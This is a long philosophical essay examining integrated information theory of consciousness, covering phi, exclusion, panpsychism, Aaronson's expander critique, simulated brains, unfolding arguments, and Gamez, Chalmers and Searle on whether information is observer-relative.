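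The photodiode therefore loses its "exactly 1 bit", because its sensor affects its detector but the detector doesn't affect the sensor, so the pair has no integrated information. A wire from the detector back to the sensor could make the pair a very small conscious system. Even without that wire, the theory must still be applied to the sensor and the detector separately, because Albantakis and colleagues allow a complex, their name for a system that has experiences, to consist of a single unit. A sensor may qualify if its present charge affects its own charge a moment later. In the 2023 version, then, the photodiode as a whole has no experience, but its components might.

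### Why only one overlapping system counts

Most brains, and most circuits with loops in them, contain many overlapping sets of units that each have some integrated information. Under IIT's exclusion axiom, only one of these sets has an experience, and it is the one with the highest φₛ. Albantakis and colleagues calculate φₛ for a toy system of three units, a, B and C. Unit a alone has a φₛ of 0.04, the three together have 0.13, and the pair of a and B has 0.17. So the pair is what IIT calls a complex, and neither a alone nor the trio has an experience. In another of their networks, six units have a φₛ of 0.15 but four of them have 0.27. An engineer studying the six would see one integrated device, but on the theory the experience belongs to the four.

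Exclusion solves Chalmers's problem of near-duplicate experiences in one brain. But Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) admit in *Integrated information theory* that it is harder to defend by introspection than the other axioms, though they find it a reasonable assumption. A woman looking at a wall can tell that her experience includes the left half of the wall and not the back of her head. But she can't tell by introspection whether a slightly smaller part of her brain is having a slightly smaller experience of its own, because she wouldn't be the one having it.

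The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch has argued that exclusion conflicts with intrinsicality. Suppose surgeons gradually added connections between two people's brains. At first each brain would have more integrated information than the combined system, and there would be two minds. Once the combined system had slightly more than either brain, a single new mind would replace both, even if the last connection hardly affected what happened inside either skull. So whether a brain has an experience of its own depends on what it is connected to. Barrett and colleagues reply that intrinsicality means only that an experience does not depend on an observer's point of view, and that matter outside a system may still affect whether it is conscious. This removes the contradiction, but the sudden disappearance of two minds remains hard to believe.

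### From a number to a felt quality

Because a number of bits can't be a quale, IIT identifies the quality of an experience with a structure. Once the units that form a complex are identified, any subset of them contributes a "distinction" if it has a cause and an effect within the complex that don't reduce to those of its parts. Two or more distinctions stand in a "relation" if their causes or effects include the same units in the same states. The distinctions and relations make up the cause–effect structure, and the sum of their phi values, written Φ, is supposed to be the quantity of consciousness.

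Systems of the same size can have very different values of Φ. Albantakis and colleagues compare two networks of six units. In one, the units form a ring and each copies the one before it. The ring is well integrated, with a φₛ of 1.74, but all its distinctions belong to single units, and its Φ is 7.65. In the other, the units have many cross-connections and respond to their inputs in different ways. This network has 27 of the 63 possible distinctions, with more than 1.5 million relations among them, and its Φ is 11,452. A network of n units can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 distinctions, so a large network's structure can be enormous.

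A silent unit contributes to this structure too. One network of five units has a Φ of 22.26. When one of its active units switches off, the network still has 23 distinctions and only a somewhat lower Φ. But if something holds that unit off, Φ drops to 3.35 because, as with Poe's raven, the unit no longer has an alternative. IIT therefore implies that a brain region whose neurons are all silent but able to fire can support an experience, perhaps of empty space, while the same region with its neurons disabled can't. This contradicts Brette's view that nothing is felt while nothing changes.

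IIT's best argument for identifying qualia with such structures concerns how space looks. Barrett and colleagues describe how Andrew Haun and Tononi modelled a flat grid of units, each connected to its neighbours. Any connected patch of the grid contributes to the structure, because cutting the patch in two always severs a connection. A scattered set of units does not contribute as a whole, because dividing it at the gaps severs no connection. The patches overlap in the same pattern as the regions a person can pick out in her visual field. The explanation does not require measuring Φ, because the connections alone determine which patches contribute.

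A similar argument links one-way chains of units to the feeling that time flows. These are achievements, because hardly any other theory offers an explanation of why space looks extended. But we would also expect the two patterns of overlap to match if experience merely depended on the grid. Nobody has yet produced such an account for colour, so IIT does not specify which structure the look of turquoise is.

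### What "identical" means, and the charge of mistaken identity

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the theory's central claim is that consciousness is identical to a certain kind of information. Albantakis and colleagues write that an experience is identical to the cause–effect structure of a complex, rather than merely corresponding to it. They do not identify the experience with the neurons, which are only what an observer can see and manipulate. They call the identity "explanatory", meaning that every feature of the experience should have a counterpart in the structure that accounts for it, with nothing left over.

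This differs from Smart's identity between sensations and brain processes. Smart began with the physical world and fitted sensations into it, whereas Tononi and colleagues begin with experience as the one thing nobody can doubt, and treat physical existence as an inference from it. Their version partly answers Pockett's complaint that information is too abstract to be a quale, since causal power belongs to particular physical things, but it does not answer her point about correspondence and identity.

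Merker, Williford and Rudrauf (2021), in *The integrated information theory of consciousness*, think that Tononi has identified consciousness with the wrong thing. In their analysis, phi measures how effectively a network with specialised parts passes information around as a whole. Brains do this, but so do large power grids, gene-regulation networks, some circuit boards and social networks, so IIT would have to call these conscious. They object that the theory's defenders embrace this result when they ought to count it against the theory. Tononi had already embraced a similar result in a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who recounts in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that Tononi defended the idea of a conscious grid.

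The journal published 23 commentaries on the article, and the response by Merker, Williford and Rudrauf (2022) counts four by IIT authors. The most direct reply to Merker and his co-authors is that phi does not measure the transfer of information. It depends on what each state of a system would cause if someone imposed it, and a network of silent units can have a high Φ while nothing passes through it. Exclusion also gives a reply about social networks, since a society has no experience if each member's brain has a higher φₛ than the whole society. Both replies are right about the points they address, but neither helps with the power grid, which has no conscious people among its components. One commentator agreed that integrated information is not identical to consciousness, and then made the same objection to the geometrical account that Merker and his co-authors prefer.

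### Ontological dust

IIT has its own form of panpsychism. To find every complex in the universe, one would take the set of units with the highest φₛ, set it aside, and repeat the search on what remained until no complexes were left. Barrett and colleagues conclude that complexes fill space and time without gaps or overlaps, so every bit of matter contributes to exactly one of them at any moment. The borders of complexes move as matter moves. Nearly all complexes are tiny and have almost no content, and Tononi calls these "ontological dust". A complex has rich experience only where matter is arranged very intricately, as in a brain.

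According to IIT, a camera chip has no experience, and presumably neither does a rock, but both are made of tiny parts that do. The second step of the argument from identity to experience everywhere is therefore false of most everyday objects but true of the matter they consist of. This is less extravagant than a world in which every information state is felt, because each piece of matter belongs to one experience instead of countless overlapping ones. But requiring integration still does not confine experience to animals.

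Barrett and colleagues don't find this panpsychism a problem. They argue that every position on consciousness looks implausible on close inspection, and that the usual materialist view has experience emerge from matter that has none, without explaining how. That is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses IIT only because it is strange, but it isn't evidence for the dust. For readers who dislike the label, they suggest calling the dust "proto-consciousness" and keeping "consciousness" for structures above some level of complexity. This change of words doesn't turn IIT into panprotopsychism, because the theory still identifies experience with the cause–effect structure of any complex, however small. It would also bring back Chalmers's question of where to draw the line.

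### The dispute over whether IIT is science

In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. A group signing as "IIT-Concerned" renewed the charge in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, arguing that the theory's central claims lack empirical support and counting its panpsychism against it. The group also worried that the theory would lead people to attribute moral status and rights too widely. Tononi and colleagues replied in the same journal that the dispute is a clash between two paradigms, one that starts from what a system does and one that starts from what experience is like. In a survey of researchers in the field, only a small minority fully accepted the label "pseudoscience".

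Panpsychism alone doesn't make a theory unscientific. General relativity has consequences for the inside of black holes that nobody outside can check, and physicists take them seriously because the theory's precise predictions have proved right elsewhere. The critics have a stronger objection when they ask what IIT has predicted. Its best-known success is an index of consciousness based on magnetic stimulation of the brain, but Barrett and colleagues say those results fit weaker versions of IIT equally well, and arguably rival theories too. They distinguish "strong" IIT, which identifies experience with the theory's quantities, from "weak" IIT, which only looks for informational measures that accompany consciousness and help explain it.

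Supporters of IIT and of a rival theory together designed a large experiment, published in 2025, that tested where in the brain the basis of consciousness lies and which patterns of connectivity go with it. It did not measure integrated information in any form. Another collaboration is testing whether an experience changes when neurons that were already silent become unable to fire. That would be a much better test of IIT, since few other theories give reason to expect a difference. But resting neurons fire a little, so the experiment can only approximate the comparison IIT calls for.

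### Phi has no value for a real brain

Barrett and colleagues also raise a more basic problem, which Barrett and Pedro Mediano first described in 2019. IIT's formulas require the probability of each next state given only the present state. The theory also requires one to consider every way of dividing a system into units, moments and states, and to choose the one that gives the most integrated information. For many of these divisions, the probability doesn't exist, because the next state also depends on earlier states.

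Suppose a traffic light goes from green to amber to red and back to green in equal steps, and someone records only whether it is red. When the light is not red, it will turn red next if it was also not red a step ago, and will not otherwise. So "not red" alone doesn't determine the probability of the next state. Someone who knows about green and amber can treat them as equally likely and get a probability of one half that red comes next, but only because the light has a known bottom level with few states. Neurons have parts, which have parts of their own, and quantities such as a neuron's voltage vary continuously with no strict upper or lower limit, so "all states equally likely" has no definite meaning for them. Barrett and Mediano considered assuming that all past histories are equally likely, and found that the answer does not always converge as one includes more of the past.

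Nobody has calculated phi for a real physical system at the level the theory requires. In 2021 the neuroscientist Angus Leung and colleagues applied the formulas to recordings from fly brains and found that phi fell under anaesthesia, but they treated a few recording sites as basic units. Barrett and colleagues reject the usual description of such figures as approximations. Newton's theory approximates a rocket's path because physicists can work out how far it may differ from Einstein's. No such formula connects phi to the measures researchers take from brain recordings, so these are only proxies, as a country's economic output is for its people's standard of living. On simple models, different proxies often move in opposite directions when the same setting changes.

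This matters for the identity claim as well as for experiments. Anyone who says that a quale is information of a certain kind has to say which things have information of that kind, and at present IIT gives no answer for a brain, a rock or an actual photodiode. Its results apply to idealised networks, and people extend them to real objects by analogy. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the problem might be solved by calculating everything from the pattern a system forms at a single instant, perhaps in its electromagnetic field, and leaving out past and future states. They recognise that this would be a major change, because the theory has always defined information by a state's possible causes and effects. In the 2008 version, for example, the photodiode's single bit was information about its past, so a theory based on single instants would have to define that bit differently.

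## A grid of logic gates and a simulated brain: integration and processing come apart

Phi may be undefined for a real brain, but it is defined for idealised networks, which are enough to distinguish two versions of the identity claim. On IIT's version, a quale is a structure of integrated information, whatever the system does with it. On the functionalist version, a quale is a certain kind of processing, whatever carries it out. Waking brains rarely give us reason to choose between the two, because they integrate a lot of information and also do a lot with it. But a circuit could integrate more information than a brain while doing only simple processing, and a computer could do everything a brain does while integrating hardly any information. IIT's version implies that the circuit has qualia and the computer has few or none, while the functionalist version implies the reverse.

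### A circuit with more phi than a brain

Aaronson's *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014) describes a machine of the first sort. Its smallest version has two registers, each holding a whole number from 0 to 4. At every step the machine replaces the numbers a and b with a + b and a + 2b, subtracting 5 as many times as needed to bring each result back into that range. So 3 and 4 become 2 and 1. To measure how strongly the first register influences the second, one holds b fixed and lets a take each of its five values. The second register then takes a different value each time, so the influence is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. The influence in the other direction is equally strong. The two add up to 4.64 bits, the most information that two such registers can hold.

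The full machine has n registers, each with p possible values, where p is a prime number much larger than n. It treats its n numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and replaces them with the polynomial's values at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n. If p is large enough, every group of new numbers depends on every group of old ones as strongly as possible. If the machine is divided in two and the smaller part has k registers, the two parts therefore influence each other by 2k log₂ p bits. For a division into halves, this influence grows without limit as n increases.

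The definition of phi that Aaronson used compares divisions by this loss relative to the size of the smaller part. Every division of his machine scores the same on that measure, so the definition doesn't select one. He therefore made half of the registers duplicate the other half. This reduces the machine's integration but creates a single weakest division, and phi is then (n/2) log₂ p, half of what the machine can hold. Aaronson saw this as a sign that the definition was fragile, since he had obtained a large phi by reducing integration. He estimated that with about 10¹⁴ registers, the machine would have a larger phi than any plausible figure for a human brain.

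Engineers use this kind of polynomial calculation in CDs and DVDs. If every stored number depends on the whole message, the message survives a scratch that destroys a few numbers. Nobody thinks this makes a DVD player conscious, and Aaronson concluded that a large phi cannot be sufficient for consciousness, though it might be necessary.

Aaronson argues that phi could stay large even if the machine were built from real logic gates, which have only a few wires each. The gates could form what mathematicians call an expander, in which each gate may have only three outgoing wires, yet every group of gates feeds a noticeably larger group. He didn't prove that phi stays large in such a circuit, but he was confident that it does. The current version of IIT assigns zero phi to any system in which influence runs one way, including a machine that only turns an input into an output. That rule would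 exclude an ordinary DVD player, but not a machine that keeps feeding its output back in as its next input, which is easy to build.

Computer scientists once overrated integration in a similar way. In the 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that any function that mixes its inputs thoroughly must need a large circuit. He then refuted his conjecture by finding thoroughly mixing circuits whose size grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. Because integration takes so little circuitry, it is a poor candidate for something as special as experience seems to be. Aaronson wrote that the brain might be an expander, a sparse but highly connected network, but that being an expander doesn't make something a brain.

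### Tononi's conscious grid

Tononi replied with a fourteen-page essay that Aaronson quotes at length. He noted that Aaronson had used an outdated version of phi, but his argument didn't depend on that. He agreed that a large expander of XOR gates, which switch on when their two inputs differ, would be conscious, and added that a plain square grid of them would be too. Cutting a square grid of 10,000 gates in half severs about 100 connections, and cutting a grid of a million gates in half severs about 1,000. Phi therefore grows roughly as the square root of the number of gates, more slowly than in an expander but still without limit. A row of gates of any length can be split by severing one connection, so its phi stays tiny.

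Tononi thereby conceded that a system can have as much phi as one likes without any intelligence, but he denied that this is absurd. Common sense once held that the Sun goes round the Earth, and he saw no reason to trust it about grids either. Aaronson replied that we learn what "consciousness" means from clear cases, such as that waking people are conscious and walls are not. We should therefore reject a theory that contradicts these cases, just as we would reject a new thermometer that showed boiling water to be colder than ice.

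Adam McKenty, a reader of Aaronson's blog, answered this well. We can feel heat in many kinds of object, but each of us is directly aware of consciousness in only one. If people could feel heat only in an electric kettle, they might well conclude that a frying pan can't be hot because it has no plug. This analogy is a reason to distrust anyone's certainty that a grid feels nothing, but Tononi still needs evidence that it feels something.

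Some of Tononi's evidence comes from the cerebellum, which has about 69 billion neurons to the cortex's 16 billion. Removing it hardly affects a person's consciousness. IIT can explain this, because the cerebellum's modules have few connections with one another. Aaronson thought it unfair to count this as a success. He argued that if we can't assume a grid is unconscious, we can't assume the cerebellum is unconscious either, since it might have an experience of its own that it can't report. Another reader pointed out that Tononi needs only the weaker fact that the cerebellum contributes nothing to the experience the person reports. That is right, but the evidence then supports IIT as an account of which parts of a brain belong to a person's experience, and has little bearing on whether a grid is conscious.

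Tononi also asked Aaronson to stare at a blank wall and notice how much there is in the experience. Every location is there at once, each to the left or right of others, above or below them, near or far. Aaronson objected that even if seeing a wall feels like something, being a wall need not. This partly misses Tononi's point, because the grid that matters for seeing the wall is the grid of neurons in the visual cortex. If that grid gives a person's experience its spatial character, perhaps a similar grid elsewhere has an experience of the same character.

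Haun and Tononi's model of felt space is the main support for this idea. *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?* (2019) works the model out in full for a row of eight units, each connected to itself and its neighbours, with every unit off. Of the 255 possible groups of units, 133 had causes and effects that didn't reduce to those of their parts, and most of these groups overlapped one another as regions of the visual field do. When the connections were scrambled, the network had 153 such groups, but none fitted into the spatial pattern. In the original row, switching on a few neighbouring units makes one patch stand out while the rest of the structure remains spatial, much as a star stands out in a dark sky.

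The scrambled network has more distinctions than the row and still wouldn't feel like space, so the arrangement of the distinctions matters and not just their number. The row also weakens one of Aaronson's objections. He had asked why a wall should count as conscious and a rope shouldn't, when a rope looks extended too. In the later work, a short row does have an extended structure, in one dimension, although a long row might not form a single complex. But the argument only gives a reason to think that a grid's experience, if it has one, is of empty space. The reason to think it has one at all still comes from the axioms.

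### An experience that never changes

Barrett and colleagues think Aaronson's objection depends on treating Φ as the amount of consciousness. They would describe a conscious state with several quantities, such as the average of Φ over time, how much the cause–effect structure varies, and how complicated that structure is. An inactive grid scores high only on average Φ. Left alone, it stays inactive, so the contents of its experience never change. It experiences an empty field, without even a sense of time. They suggest that the grid has one experience when someone assembles it and no more while it remains inactive, which is close to Brette's view of frozen people.

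This makes the conscious grid easier to accept but somewhat weakens the theory. IIT's official claim is that Φ measures the quantity of consciousness, yet Barrett and colleagues concede that it isn't clear what aspect of experience Φ captures. They also grant that a grid with any experience at all remains counterintuitive, and they doubt that IIT's quantities could ever account for a sense of self or the capacity to suffer. Their reply covers only a grid that does nothing. Aaronson's polynomial machine can change state at every step when fed its own output, and its connections are far less uniform than a grid's. Two of the three proposed quantities might therefore be high for it too, even though it would only be doing arithmetic on a list of numbers.

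A functionalist can explain more simply why neither machine has experience. On this view, experience consists in processing that neither machine does, since neither can perceive, use memory or guide behaviour. This fits most people's intuitions about circuits, but it also commits the functionalist to saying that a simulated brain would have experience, which many people find almost as strange as experience in a circuit.

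### The simulated brain

Suppose a computer simulates a woman's brain exactly, neuron by neuron, and controls a body that talks and moves as hers did. If a quale is a certain kind of processing, and the simulation is detailed enough to include that processing, the computer has her qualia. But Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch wrote in *Consciousness* (2014) that even computers running faithful simulations of the human brain "would experience next to nothing".

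Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, tested the claim on a small scale. They compared a simple system of on–off units with a basic computer, also built from on–off units, that stores its instructions in memory. The computer simulated the other system perfectly, but according to IIT, the two have different experiences. This result did not depend on what the simulated system did, so they concluded that a computer might be able to simulate a person's neurons without having that person's experience.

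The reason is the hardware. Two neurons that excite each other act on each other directly. In the computer, two memory cells hold the neurons' states but do not act on each other. A processor reads the cells, works out the next states and writes them back, and the same processor handles everything else the computer does. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that such a computer would probably break down into many small parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever software it ran. So a computer would have much the same experience, Tononi's dust, whether it was simulating a brain or running a spreadsheet.

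Under IIT, consciousness doesn't require living tissue. According to the same work, a silicon brain whose parts were connected like those of a natural one would be conscious in the way people are. Arvan and Maley report in *Panpsychism and AI Consciousness* that Koch has similarly concluded that engineers may need to lay out electronics on the brain's principles to build a machine that feels something.

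A commenter on Aaronson's blog pointed out that, under integrated information theory, a large grid would be highly conscious but a computer simulating it would not be. Aaronson added that for any system with a large phi, one could build another that behaves identically but has a small phi. This made him doubt that a large phi is even necessary for consciousness.

Some people think a simulation obviously can't have experience, because a simulated storm doesn't make the computer windy. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, reply that this comparison assumes its conclusion. A simulated pocket calculator really does add, so whether a simulated brain would have experience depends on whether experience is more like wind or more like addition. Kanai and Ma don't claim that every simulation is conscious, only that anyone who denies that a simulation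 is conscious must name the structure it lacks. Proponents of IIT can name one, direct causal power among the parts, but whether experience needs it is still disputed.

A simulated Tononi would write the same papers, which is a difficulty for IIT. It too would declare that its own experience is the one thing it can't doubt, and according to IIT it would be wrong, or nearly so. A defender can reply, without contradiction, that the real Tononi is certain because he has the experience, not because of the reasoning that puts it into words. But the simulation shows that the brain's processing is enough to explain why anyone writes the axiom down, so writing it down is not evidence that integrated information is present.

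Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, distinguish five levels at which a system can be described. From coarsest to finest, these are its behaviour, its computations, its causal structure, and two levels that bring in the living organism and its environment. Systems that match at a finer level also match at the coarser ones, but not the other way round. A brain and its simulation match in behaviour and computation but differ in causal structure, so on their account the dispute is over which level determines experience. When they applied their method to current language models, their illustrative credences in consciousness ran from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending as much on how they weighted the levels as on how they interpreted the evidence.

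### Unfolding a loop

Functionalists have used this gap between behaviour and causal structure to argue against IIT. Kanai and Ma take the argument from a 2019 paper by Adrien Doerig and colleagues and illustrate it with a loop of two units, X and Y, which one can picture as a lamp with a button. The lamp is lit whenever X is on. At every tick, X copies Y's last state. Y copies X's last state, or takes the opposite state if someone is pressing the button. If both units start off, one press switches Y on. The on state then passes back and forth between them, so the lamp flashes at every second tick until the next press. While nobody presses the button, the units copy each other, like the pair for which Tononi calculated a phi of 2 bits in 2008.

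To unfold the loop, an engineer builds a separate copy of X and Y for every tick. Each copy passes its states to the next, and the button acts on each copy at its own tick. For any series of presses, the lamp lights up at exactly the same moments as before, but influence now runs only one way, so phi is zero. The unfolded device is much larger, since an hour of flashing at a thousand ticks a second takes 3.6 million copies. Still, any network with loops can be unfolded for any limited period, including, in principle, a brain for a lifetime.

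Researchers test theories of consciousness by comparing what a theory implies about someone's experience with what that person reports. A person and her unfolded twin would give the same reports under every test, but IIT implies that the person has rich experience and the twin has none. If researchers believe the twin, they must conclude that IIT is false. If they don't, it is unclear why the person's identical reports should count as evidence for IIT.

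IIT's defenders accept that such pairs exist and construct their own. Albantakis and colleagues describe three networks that have the same outward behavior and go through equivalent sequences of internal states. Two of them have the same φₛ but completely different sets of distinctions, and one of the two has a much lower Φ, 3.64. They say this illustrates that you can't infer what a system is from what it does. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) adds that neither such pairs nor increasingly capable machines will settle the question. It argues that people should choose the theory that best explains human consciousness and then apply it to the other cases.

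This is a fair answer to half of the argument. Researchers trust a person's reports partly because she has a brain like theirs, and they know from their own case that such brains have experience. That reason doesn't apply to an unfolded twin, so they can doubt the twin's reports without doubting hers. Functionalists, for their part, have no way to check that the twin does have experience.

The other half of the argument is harder to answer. In human beings, causal structure and processing change together, so explaining human consciousness may not show which of them it depends on. Haun and Tononi predict that altering the connections in the visual cortex would warp the space a person sees, even if the activity there stayed the same. But a person can report the warp only if something changes in the activity that produces her speech, and a functionalist can then attribute the warp to the changed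 processing. The planned experiment with silent neurons faces the same problem. If disabling them left all other activity unchanged, the person would say the same things even if her experience changed.

Functionalists also face a problem here, because if only inputs and outputs mattered, a huge table listing the right output for every possible history of inputs would also have experience. For the lamp and 100 ticks, such a table needs more than 10³⁰ entries, and using it involves only looking up entries. Kanai and Ma therefore give up the idea that identical inputs and outputs guarantee identical experience. They compare systems by how they would respond to interference with their internal parts. If someone holds Y off in the looped lamp, the lamp goes dark and stays dark, however often someone presses the button. No single unit in the unfolded lamp has this role. Holding one copy of Y off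 directly affects one tick, and a later press can set the lamp flashing again, so one would have to hold every later copy of Y off too.

On this view a functionalist can deny that the twin is conscious without accepting IIT, though Kanai and Ma leave open whether experience needs a lasting component like Y. But then functionalists, like IIT's defenders, can't tell from behaviour alone whether a system is conscious. Functionalists still disagree with IIT about the simulated brain. Kanai and Ma would accept a loop whose X and Y are registers in a computer's memory, provided that changing one register changes what happens next in the right way. IIT's defenders would not, because the registers affect each other only through the processor. Both sides agree that the registers' states must be real states of the machine, not just labels that a programmer has given them.

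## The memory chip: whether information is in the object or in the reader

Anyone who requires the states of a memory register to be real states of the machine has to say how they differ from labels that someone has put on it. In *Information Theories of Consciousness*, the computer scientist David Gamez opens up a computer to look for the information in it, and finds silicon, copper and dust. According to the manual, the information is in the memory cells, but these contain only electrons. Gamez measures the voltages of 24 cells, picks a threshold, and writes 1 for each voltage above it and 0 for each one below.

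### Two words from the same voltages

The table lists the 24 voltages, four to a row, with the digits that two different thresholds produce.

| Voltages | Threshold 0.75 volts | Threshold 0.55 volts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.8, 1.1, 1.0 | 0111 | 1111 |
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.9, 0.1 | 0010 | 0110 |
| 0.0, 1.5, 1.4, 0.5 | 0110 | 0110 |
| 0.1, 1.5, 0.7, 0.8 | 0101 | 0111 |
| 0.3, 1.2, 1.3, 0.0 | 0110 | 0110 |
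| 0.4, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 | 0100 | 0111 |

With the threshold at 0.75 volts, Gamez divides the digits into groups of eight, which are the binary forms of 114, 101 and 100. In ASCII, the standard code for storing text, these numbers stand for r, e and d, so the chip seems to contain the word "red". He then lowers the threshold to 0.55 volts, which changes five digits, and divides all 24 digits into groups of six. The numbers are now 61, 38, 29 and 39, which stand for b, l, u and e in a code he invents.

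Gamez uses "interface" to mean a way of measuring an object and interpreting the measurements, and he holds that there is no information without one. The observer chooses the interface, but the object then determines the result, so anyone who applies the first interface to these cells will get "red". In Gamez's view, however, there is no correct answer to which word is really in the chip.

The second reading depends more on the reader than the first does. If Gamez had kept to groups of eight and ASCII, the lower threshold would have given him 246, 103 and 103. ASCII has no character for 246, and 103 is the letter g. "Blue" appears only because he wrote a code that produces it. He also says one could read the whole of *Madame Bovary* from the chip, using an interface that pairs these 24 digits with the text of the novel. But 24 binary digits can distinguish only about 16.8 million alternatives,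 and there are vastly more possible texts of that length. The interface would contain the novel, and the chip would supply at most a label for it.

### What Gamez concludes about brains

Gamez uses the chip to argue against theories that link consciousness with patterns of information, regardless of the material the patterns occur in. Suppose a neuroscientist finds a pattern P in a woman's brain whenever she sees turquoise. To get P, he had to measure something, such as which neurons were firing, and interpret the measurements. Suppose the woman is later under a general anaesthetic and sees nothing. Her brain is in a different state, but someone can write a new interface that interprets this state as P. If P is in her brain both when she sees turquoise and when she sees nothing, it doesn't correlate with her experience, so it can't be her experience.

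He also concludes that the choice of interface makes no difference to what the object does. If we counted voltages above 0.8 as 0 and those below as 1, the digits would be completely different, but the computer would go through the same physical states. So the information doesn't cause anything the computer does, and presumably the same is true of a brain. This matters because researchers measure experience through people's reports, and Gamez requires whatever correlates with an experience to help cause the report of it. Searle had used a similar argument against explaining behaviour by unconscious information. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Consciousness and Language*, he held that a causal explanation must cite "real features of the real world", and that observer-relative information is not one of them.

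### Restricting the readings

The argument about the anaesthetised brain works only if the neuroscientist changes the interface from one examination to the next. If he has to use the same interface both times, he may well find P in the waking brain and not in the anaesthetised one, just as "red" appears in this chip and not in one with different voltages. But he then needs a reason for using that interface. Gamez imagines two researchers who study the same conscious brain with different interfaces and find different patterns. He likes one of them more than the other, but that is no reason to prefer that researcher's pattern.

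In *Are Information or Data Patterns Correlated with Consciousness?*, Gamez considers several ways to make the choice of what to measure in a brain less arbitrary. Someone could measure the firing of neurons, but also their temperatures, whether a group of them fired an odd or even number of times in the last second, or how far each one is from the North Pole. If researchers measure only firing, they can find patterns that are present in waking brains and absent in unconscious ones. Gamez replies that this would link consciousness to a pattern in neurons, not to a pattern of information, because the same pattern might appear in some other measurement of the unconscious brain.

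That is a good reply to anyone who claims that the pattern could be in anything. But a defender of the information view can say that only patterns among states that affect one another count. Neurons' firing meets this condition, but their distance from the North Pole doesn't, since neurons don't respond to it. In his *Endnotes*, Gamez remarks that this distance is a property of the neuron and the pole combined, which is a reason to leave it out of any theory of consciousness.

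Another option is to look for a pattern that is absent from every kind of measurement when the brain is unconscious. Nobody could complete this search, because there may be infinitely many kinds of measurement. But if made-up codes are excluded, such a pattern could still exist, because the temperatures of neurons in an anaesthetised brain need not form the pattern that their firing forms in a waking one.

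As a third option, Tononi has suggested calculating phi for each kind of measurement and using whichever gives the highest value. In Gamez's invented example, the conscious brain scores highest, at 9, when researchers measure neurons. The unconscious brain scores highest, at 4, when they measure glia, the brain's other main type of cell. A cut-off of 5 would then tell the two brains apart without an observer choosing what to measure. Gamez points out that two kinds of measurement might tie for the highest value but pick out different parts of the brain. An exact tie seems unlikely, and a bigger problem is that there is no phi value for a real brain. Still, a rule of this sort would block Gamez's argument, because the claim that an unconscious brain contains every pattern found in a conscious one is true only if any interface is acceptable. Once interfaces are restricted, the claim becomes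 an empirical question.

### A threshold that belongs to the machine

Chalmers restricts the readings differently, counting a difference only if it has an effect along some causal pathway. In a memory chip, that pathway runs through the circuit that reads the cells. Suppose this circuit switches at 0.75 volts. Raising the last cell from 0.6 volts to 0.7 doesn't change what the computer does. Raising it to 0.8 changes the last digit to 1, so the third number becomes 101 and the screen shows "ree". The 0.55-volt reading distinguishes a cell at 0.5 volts from one at 0.6, but that difference has no effect on what the computer does. The 0.75-volt threshold is therefore a property of the machine, and nobody can change it by adopting another interface.

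The same point is a reply to Gamez's second conclusion. Choosing a new interface on paper has no effect on the computer, but changing a digit in Chalmers's sense does, because two voltages count as different digits only if they have different effects. Gamez considers a similar reply in his notes, but objects that the chip would then have to embody every set of information that anyone could read from it, and that such a mixture could hardly move the machine from one state to the next. But a defender of Chalmers's definition needs the chip to embody only the set that the circuit responds to.

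If the processor handles the cells eight at a time, the grouping belongs to the machine too, and perhaps so do the letter shapes that appear on the screen. But those shapes are a word for a colour only because there are people who read English. Chalmers can accept this because information in his sense carries no meaning, and the word "red" is in any case different from the way red looks.

An engineer could connect a second computer to the same cells, with a circuit that switches at 0.55 volts. Both sets of digits would then be objective, but each would exist only relative to one of the computers. Similarly, a mill is upstream of a bridge whatever anyone thinks, but only while the bridge stands. Chalmers's definition therefore answers the objection that information is observer-relative, but the chip still doesn't have its information by itself. Qualia don't seem to be relative in this way,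 since nobody expects turquoise to look different because someone has attached a second device to the viewer's brain. Chalmers declines to give precise criteria for when a system realizes an information space, and says that working them out is part of developing the theory.

One might reply that the parts of a brain that send and receive information belong to the same system, as when the visual cortex affects the areas that produce speech. Gamez allows that if one part of a system reads another, the information might be intrinsic to the whole system. But he objects that it would be unclear where the information was, and that nobody had proposed a way to measure it without applying an interface from outside. IIT is an attempt to locate the information and measure it without such an interface.

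### Searle against Koch and Tononi

In January 2013 Searle reviewed Koch's book *Consciousness: Confessions of a Romantic Reductionist*, which defends IIT, and argued that no theory based on information could succeed. A blog post, *consciousness, information theory, and brain bugs* (2013), quotes some of the review. Searle distinguishes mountains and tectonic plates, which exist whatever anyone thinks of them, from money and marriage, which exist only because people treat certain things as money or marriage. A pain exists only for the person who feels it, but like a mountain it doesn't depend on an observer's attitude. He argues that information outside conscious minds is like money. The mercury in a thermometer knows nothing about temperature, and "just expands or contracts in a way that we can use to gain information". If information exists only because conscious beings interpret things,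 then a theory that explains consciousness by information already presupposes consciousness.

The amount of information in a physical system depends on which states one counts as different, so the blogger is too quick to object that it doesn't depend on the presence of an observer. The chip's voltages run from 0.0 to 1.5 in steps of a tenth. Someone who distinguishes all sixteen values, and takes them to be equally likely, gets 4 bits from each cell and 96 bits in all. Someone who uses a single threshold gets at most 24 bits. A better answer to Searle is that the machine's own circuit responds to a single threshold, so 24 is the right number for that pathway.

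Searle's argument is strongest against the view that a quale is semantic information. In his 1997 exchange with Chalmers, *Consciousness and the Philosophers*, Searle said that tree rings are information about a tree's age only to someone who can interpret them. The rings correlate with the tree's age whether or not anyone observes them, but it is much less clear whether they are *about* its age when nobody uses them that way. A brain state may likewise correlate with turquoise things, but if the experience is information about turquoise, something has to make the state about turquoise. That can't be an inner reader, because the reader would need experiences too.

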